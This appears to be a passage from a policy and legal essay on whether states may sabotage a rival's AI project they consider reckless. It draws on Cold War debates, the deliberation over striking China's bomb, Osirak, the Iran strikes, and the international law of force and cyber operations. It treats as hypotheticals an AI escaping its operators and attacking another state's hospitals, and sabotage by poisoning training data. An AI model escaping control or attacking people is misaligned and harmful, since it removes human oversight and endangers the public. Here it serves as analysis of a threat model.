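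Bargaining is the best explanation for the public statements, but it doesn't explain Brezhnev's fear at the 1972 exercise, which he had no reason to stage for his own generals, or Brown's admission, which weakened his government's threat. These suggest that the two sides' leaders agreed more in private than their doctrines did, and that fear of escalation restrained both. If so, the disagreement was smaller than it looked, which makes it a poor test of whether restraint survives a large one.

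### What Washington asked Moscow about China's bomb

In 1963, American leaders feared what China would do with a nuclear weapon and debated whether to attack its program before it succeeded. Their fear resembles fear of domination by a rival more than fear of losing control of AI, but the question of whether to attack a rival's project early is the same. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

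In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce Beijing, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists, air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. They wrote in their covering memo that open military force was unrealistic if the United States acted alone. They thought China might give in quickly instead of escalating if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

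In May, Bundy suggested a private talk about China's nuclear program to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, but Dobrynin turned the conversation to an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained, because states without them shouted the loudest.

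Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind, and Bundy later said that the discussions had been only talk. But Burr and Richelson show that the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963, and that American officials also studied commando raids with Taiwan. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without being shot down.

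Khrushchev may have been more worried than he sounded, since the Soviet Union had already stopped helping China's nuclear programme and had never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. But he was also trying to repair relations with Beijing, and news of a plot with Washington against a fellow communist state would have been a disaster for him. Dobrynin's complaint about the NATO force suggests that Moscow might have asked for a concession on the force in return for cooperating. Some American officials were willing to make one, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that too many allies were involved.

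### Why no strike came

Kennedy had called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone in his government had carefully analysed what it would change. In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did that analysis and concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China without being destroyed in return. Kennedy probably never read the study, but Rusk did and was impressed. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives the study more credit than the records support, since there were several other reasons not to attack.

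The argument was still going on in September 1964, a month before China's first test. A memo in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China* records a lunch at which Henry Rowen of the Defense Department argued for an attack and Robert Johnson answered him. The table draws on the memo and on Burr and Richelson's account of Johnson's earlier study of military action.

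| Question | Rowen | Robert Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is a Chinese bomb? | Little change at first, but very grave over 15 years | Little change, except psychologically |
| What would an attack achieve? | Two to five years' delay, and China might not rebuild | Perhaps four or five years' delay, then a better protected programme |
| How might China retaliate? | In kind, though it was unclear where | Possibly against Taiwan or American bases |
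| How would other countries react? | With fear, perhaps followed by relief | With accusations of racism and of risking war |

The two men nearly agreed about how long an attack would delay China's bomb, but they disagreed about how much the delay mattered because they differed on how dangerous they thought the bomb would be. Others at the lunch said that Rowen had assumed the best about an American attack and the worst about China, and he cheerfully agreed.

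Two days earlier, on 15 September, President Johnson had approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation. They left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, and another approach to Moscow. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States. Burr and Richelson write that this reply effectively settled the argument. It ruled out joint action, but Johnson had already decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone.

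Johnson had other reasons for caution. He was running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Burr and Richelson can't say how much each reason mattered, or what Kennedy would have done had he lived.

The Soviet refusal still mattered because it kept the expected losses from an attack high. In the running illustration, B starts to strike at 74.8 if it expects to lose 15 from escalation. If a third power's support halved that loss, B would start at 69.6. An alarmed government therefore has reason to look for partners, and a third state that isn't alarmed can restrain it just by refusing support.

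Poor intelligence was another reason to hold back, and the intelligence was worse than officials knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought China might never be able to finish. A raid on Baotou alone, one of the options, would have missed the Lanzhou plant. In August 1964 the CIA could see a test tower in satellite photographs but still predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, and the test took place on 16 October.

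China could hardly have worked out what Washington intended. Robert Komer, the White House official who wrote the memo about the lunch, suggested that if anyone was planning an attack, the best cover would be to spread word of a decision against it. A Chinese spy who heard about the real decision not to attack would therefore have had reason to doubt it.

The officials who expected China to be cautious were right. The United States and the Soviet Union later switched positions on the danger, much as the United States and China have on runaway AI. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Moscow threatened China's nuclear programme, and Richard Nixon learned that Soviet leaders were far more worried about the programme than he was.

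### How far the comparison with AI goes

By the time of these disputes, officials knew what nuclear weapons do, because the United States had destroyed two cities with them and both superpowers had carried out many tests. They disagreed about how people would behave. With AI, governments also disagree about what the technology itself will do, and no one has seen a large-scale loss of control that could settle the matter.

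The debate about limited war is somewhat closer to the AI case than the debate about China's bomb. Nobody had ever seen two nuclear powers exchange strikes, so both sides relied on theories, models and games, as rivals must for a future AI. They never resolved the question, yet neither used a nuclear weapon. However, they agreed on a conspicuous place to stop, before the first explosion. AI rivals would not find a similarly conspicuous stopping point in a capability score of 56.7 or 87.2 on an arbitrary scale.

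Cold War governments also gave up less by showing restraint. Not firing a nuclear weapon sacrifices very little on an ordinary day, while a government that holds back its AI gives up money, knowledge and perhaps its lead for as long as it waits.

Soviet pessimism was a deterrent because Soviet commanders could act on it and turn a small war into a large one. State B's belief that state A's AI project will escape control does not make the escape more likely, so the belief gives A something to fear only if B also makes a threat.

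In both Cold War cases, the feared event also depended on someone's decision. Robert Johnson was relaxed about a Chinese bomb because the United States could still deter China from using it. Nuclear forces could cause accidents too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. But somebody would still have had to order a launch. An AI could escape its operators without anyone deciding that it should, and a threat of retaliation would then come too late. The success of waiting in 1964 is therefore weak evidence that an alarmed state can safely wait now.

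AI systems are also harder to count than nuclear weapons, because photographs of a data centre show even less about the systems inside than satellite photographs showed about China's bomb.

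## Whether law permits sabotage of a project judged reckless

In 1964 President Johnson's advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's AI laboratory before anything had gone wrong would face a similar difficulty today, because international law lets a state use force on its own initiative only in self-defence. Covert sabotage that breaks nothing is much easier to justify legally.

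### Force, armed attack and imminence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must tell the Council what it has done. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a state that uses force bears the burden of justifying it.

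Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before an attack begins. The traditional standard comes from an incident in December 1837, when British forces crossed into American waters and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An opinion article in The Statesman says this standard still prevails.

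After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration wanted a looser test for when a state may strike first. Its 2002 National Security Strategy argued for acting against terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. In 2004, a UN High-level Panel accepted action against an imminent attack but rejected the looser test. If a threat was serious but not imminent, the panel wanted the worried state to take its evidence to the Security Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

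In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a middle position. He would judge imminence by factors including how probable the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there is likely to be a later chance to stop it. He wrote these principles for attacks by terrorist groups, but the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memo defending American strikes on Iran, cites them in a dispute between states.

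### A danger that nobody intends

All these standards assume that someone is planning an attack, but in the running illustration, state A isn't. Its project stands at 77.5, where B puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and A puts it at 1%. If the AI escapes, nobody in A will have decided to use force against B. Lawyers are still working out how much intention matters to the ban on force, the subject of Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (2026). But even if an accident could count as force, a lawyer would still have to explain how an accident that hasn't happened is an armed attack.

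Bethlehem's factors help B more than Webster's formula does, because the harm would be enormous and B might have no later chance to prevent it. But another of his factors is the probability of the harm, which the two states disagree about. A thinks the harm is very unlikely.

B would have a better case once an AI had escaped. Some governments claim a right to use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group operating there, although many lawyers reject the doctrine. If an AI running on A's servers were attacking another state's hospitals, that state could make a similar argument. By then a strike might be too late, which is why B wanted to act at 77.5.

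### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the problem of the missing attacker by arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They start from MAIM's premise that superintelligence could yield weapons able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. In their example, American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Rivals would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence, and sabotage would be a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power.

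This is a plausible prediction of how frightened governments would think, but it is weak as law. The UN Charter does not use the term "act of war", so a state that wanted to strike would still have to show an actual or imminent armed attack. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires the use of armed force, and building a powerful technology is not a use of armed force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found no general rule limiting a state's armaments beyond the limits it has accepted. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, considers international law's regulation of peacetime preparation for war glaringly inadequate, particularly when it involves disruptive technologies.

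Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, analyse a nearly identical case, with China as the target, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They conclude that Chinese AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja also weaken their claim that the threat is imminent by expecting an intelligence recursion to last months to years. A government with months to respond has some choice of means and time to deliberate. A claim about dominance also does not cover a state that is merely wrong about whether its AI is safe.

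The best reply from defenders of sabotage is that legal norms will adapt. Customary law changes when enough states behave in a new way and accept that behaviour as lawful, and states could speed this up with a treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a draft treaty banning superintelligence. Article XII of the draft would let parties sabotage or bomb a forbidden project as a last resort, given "credible evidence". The other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression, and an executive council would review each action.

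Between the parties, such a treaty would work as advance consent. But the draft also covers states that never signed, and a treaty can't remove a non-party's protection under the Charter. A new norm would apply to everyone, and most of the leading projects are American, so the United States would be giving its rivals a legal argument for sabotaging US companies.

### Missiles, malicious code and quiet sabotage

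The legal obstacles shrink as sabotage becomes less destructive. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by experts working with NATO's cyber defence centre, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of physical force. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* reports that states generally agree that an operation counts as a use of force if it has effects like those of a physical attack, such as causing a train collision. Some states would also count an operation that stops a system working without damaging it.

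| Action against A's project | Is it force? | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroy a data centre | Yes | No armed attack to defend against |
| Malicious code disables cooling and burns out chips | Probably, if the damage is serious | The same |
| Poisoned data makes a training run fail | Probably not | The ban on coercive intervention, and perhaps sovereignty |
| Spies copy the project's plans | No | No general ban on espionage |

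Stuxnet, the code that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, belongs in the second row. Corn and Jensen note that many lawyers consider it a use of force, but that no state has called it one.

They think carefully designed data poisoning could avoid breaking any rule. The rule it is most likely to break is the principle of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other has the right to decide. Whether sabotage is coercive depends on its purpose. It might not be if the aim is to slow a project down, but it might be if the aim is to dictate A's choices. This is a problem for MAIM, under which sabotage is meant to signal that A should change course, because the clearer that signal is, the more the sabotage looks like coercion.

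The United States and China also disagree about operations at this level. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, doubted that international law generally forbids cyber operations on another state's territory without that state's consent. In its published positions from 2021, China gave much more weight to sovereignty in cyberspace and warned against applying the law of war there too quickly. If an American agency poisoned Chinese training data, the two governments could sincerely disagree about whether the operation was lawful.

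Secrecy doesn't change this analysis, because a state is responsible for what its intelligence services do, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* explains. But secrecy makes self-defence harder to plead, because a government can't report an operation to the Security Council and also deny it.

The ICJ advised in 1996 that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Iran relied on the ban on threats in February 2026, when it complained to the UN about American talk of an attack, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran Warns of Escalating US Threats, Reaffirms Right to Self-Defense* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, but on the Court's reasoning, a state that announced it would bomb data centres would probably break the law even before it attacked.

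### Whether a data centre is a lawful target

A missile strike on A's data centre would start an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict would then determine whether the building was a legitimate target. Whether B had any right to use force is a separate question.

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Past use for training a military AI is not enough, because the building must be in military use now or be intended for it. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian.

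Nobody has shown publicly whether any military was using those data centres. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judges the attacks likely war crimes, while in Just Security's analysis the answer depends on whether the buildings were in military use. Outsiders will often be unable to tell. The Intercept (2026) reports that Google's general cloud can handle both military and civilian work, and that commercial and military secrecy hide which servers do which.

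If A's project is civilian, B's fear that the model will escape does not make the building that houses it a military target. B would have a stronger legal case if it could show that A's armed forces planned to use the model. The law on targets therefore gives more support to a strike motivated by fear of domination than to one motivated by fear of lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would reduce deaths in a strike but would not make a civilian building a lawful target.

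### Countermeasures, necessity and the duty to prevent harm

A state that can't claim self-defence may still have an excuse for breaking a lesser rule. The main excuses appear in the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act, to make that state stop. It can't involve force, it must be proportionate, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible. Corn and Jensen think countermeasures are mostly unavailable against Chinese AI research, because in most cases the research is not a prohibited intervention. The Commission also warned that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it is wrong about the other state's conduct, its own act is unlawful.

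Necessity under Article 25 does not require wrongdoing by the target. B would have to show that sabotage was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of A's. B could not plead necessity if it had contributed to the danger, so a state that was also racing would have trouble invoking it. The plea also cannot excuse aggression.

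The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil, and nobody objected. That case is very different from sabotaging a working laboratory that its owner considers safe, because the oil was already leaking and efforts to save the ship had failed.

In 1997 the ICJ ruled on a case closer to a disputed danger. Hungary had abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage, and pleaded necessity. The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if its arrival is certain and inevitable. Fear that a peril might exist was not enough, and the state making the plea was not the sole judge of whether its plea was justified. At 77.5, B would fail this test on its own figures, because it thinks the project is more likely than not still below the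 threshold.

B's strongest legal argument is probably the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In separate articles, also from 2001, the Commission included activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous harm" among those that require precautions. A's own estimate of the risk at 77.5 is 1%, which might well be enough. B would only have to persuade A that a 1% chance of global ruin deserves precautions, even if A still believed the danger threshold was far off.

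Those articles would require A to assess the risk, notify the states it might affect and consult them. If the states still disagreed after six months, any of them could demand an impartial fact-finding commission. These procedures suit the dispute between A and B, though six months is a long time in AI development. The articles are not a treaty, however. They also cover harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, so A could argue that they don't apply to software.

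If A refused even to assess the risk, B could claim that A had breached the underlying duty and respond with countermeasures. Interrupting a training run for a few weeks would fit the rules on countermeasures better than destroying the chips would. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe, governments responded with a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, and none claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked its country.

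### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution also noted testimony from a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency, that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily.

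The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* recalls that the United States said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" could not by itself justify force. This is the most direct precedent against the act-of-war claim. Iraq went on to pursue a secret uranium programme, so the legal judgment doesn't show that Israel's fear was baseless.

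In June 2025 the disagreement was between allies, over how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June, calling this its last window of opportunity, and the United States bombed three sites nine days later. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Megerian and Klepper reported that President Trump dismissed her testimony and said Iran had been "very close". Sherman (2025) found that experts' estimates of the time Iran needed to make a usable bomb ranged from months to two years.

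American and Israeli agencies share most of their information about Iran but often interpret it differently, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Michigan Public (2025) explains that Israeli officials tended to treat each advance in Iran's nuclear programme as movement towards a bomb, while American analysts gave more weight to whether Iran's leader had authorised one. Sharing intelligence does not remove a disagreement about what counts as the danger, and rivals, who share far less, should expect to disagree more.

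Lawyers were also divided, though not evenly. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, argued within hours of Israel's attack that it was almost certainly illegal because no Iranian attack was imminent, according to Just Security's summary. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the opposite view, interpreting imminence in light of weapons of mass destruction. Federica D'Alessandra says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that a "last window" argument depends on whether Iran was assembling a weapon at the time.

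The strikes also made the disputed facts harder to establish. They cut off inspections, and the Agency could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). Sabotaging an AI project could have the same effect if A responded by expelling inspectors and moving its work to a secret site.

### The second attack on Iran

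The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March, Gabbard stated in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its nuclear capability since the previous summer. Trump, however, had called the threat imminent. WABE's *US intel official says Iran's regime still intact* reports that when asked about this, Gabbard replied that the president, not the intelligence agencies, was responsible for deciding what is imminent.

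The official legal case did not settle on imminence either. In a letter the United Nations published as *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the American ambassador claimed self-defence in a continuing conflict and said that peaceful measures had failed. The State Department's memo of 21 April expressly did not rely on imminence. The department argued that an armed conflict with Iran was already under way, so the United States did not need a new justification for using force.

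A government attacking an AI project would find it hard to use that argument unless it was already fighting the project's owner. It could make better use of a footnote in the memo, where the State Department argues that the "last effective opportunity" to prevent a nuclear attack comes before a hostile state obtains the weapon. A government afraid of superintelligence could argue much the same about the last training run. But the footnote concerns a "self-avowedly hostile actor", not a careless laboratory.

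Most international lawyers considered the 2026 attack on Iran illegal, while many Western governments reacted mildly or supported it. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* suggests that these governments may accept some illegal acts as legitimate, or may be reviving an old "right of self-preservation" against existential threats. B could invoke that right, but so could every other frightened government, which is why the article describes it as so open to abuse. Much of the sympathy for the attack also seems to have come from Iran's own conduct, including its killing of protesters and its support for armed groups. An attack on a rival that had done nothing worse than take an optimistic view of AI safety would attract less support.

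### Who decides when estimates differ

Each government first judges for itself whether a project is reckless. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Other states judge the sabotage afterwards, by condemning it, helping or saying nothing.

They have no agreed standard of evidence to apply. The ICJ has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges, which is far more demanding than the draft treaty's "credible evidence". In the running illustration, B would like to strike at 74.8. By its own estimates, B would have to wait until 80 if the law required catastrophe to be more likely than not, and until 86.7 if it required a 75% probability. A plans to stop at 87.2 anyway. A tribunal that adopted A's estimates would not find catastrophe more likely than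 not until 100.

A legal standard strict enough to prevent most mistaken attacks would almost never allow a frightened state to act, while a looser one would mostly let it act on what it already believed. In nuclear disputes, other governments can at least consult the findings of an inspection agency, but AI has no equivalent.

Legal arguments did not stop the attacks on Iraq or Iran. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* contends that the Trump administration no longer even pretends to comply with the law. That seems overstated, given the letter and the memo, but the memo appeared almost two months after the bombing began, so it can hardly have restrained the bombing.

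Law probably restrains attackers more through third parties. Spain openly rejected the 2026 operation, and an attacker that loses its partners' support has more to fear from escalation. If a weak legal case raised B's expected loss from 15 to 20, B's threshold for striking would rise only from 74.8 to 77.5. The rules also give a worried government a reason to prefer covert sabotage to missiles, which lowers the immediate danger of war but makes it harder for the target to understand why it was attacked.

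If B did strike, A would call the attack aggression, and B would accuse A of having neglected its duty to protect other countries from disaster. Under current law, A's accusation would be much easier to prove.
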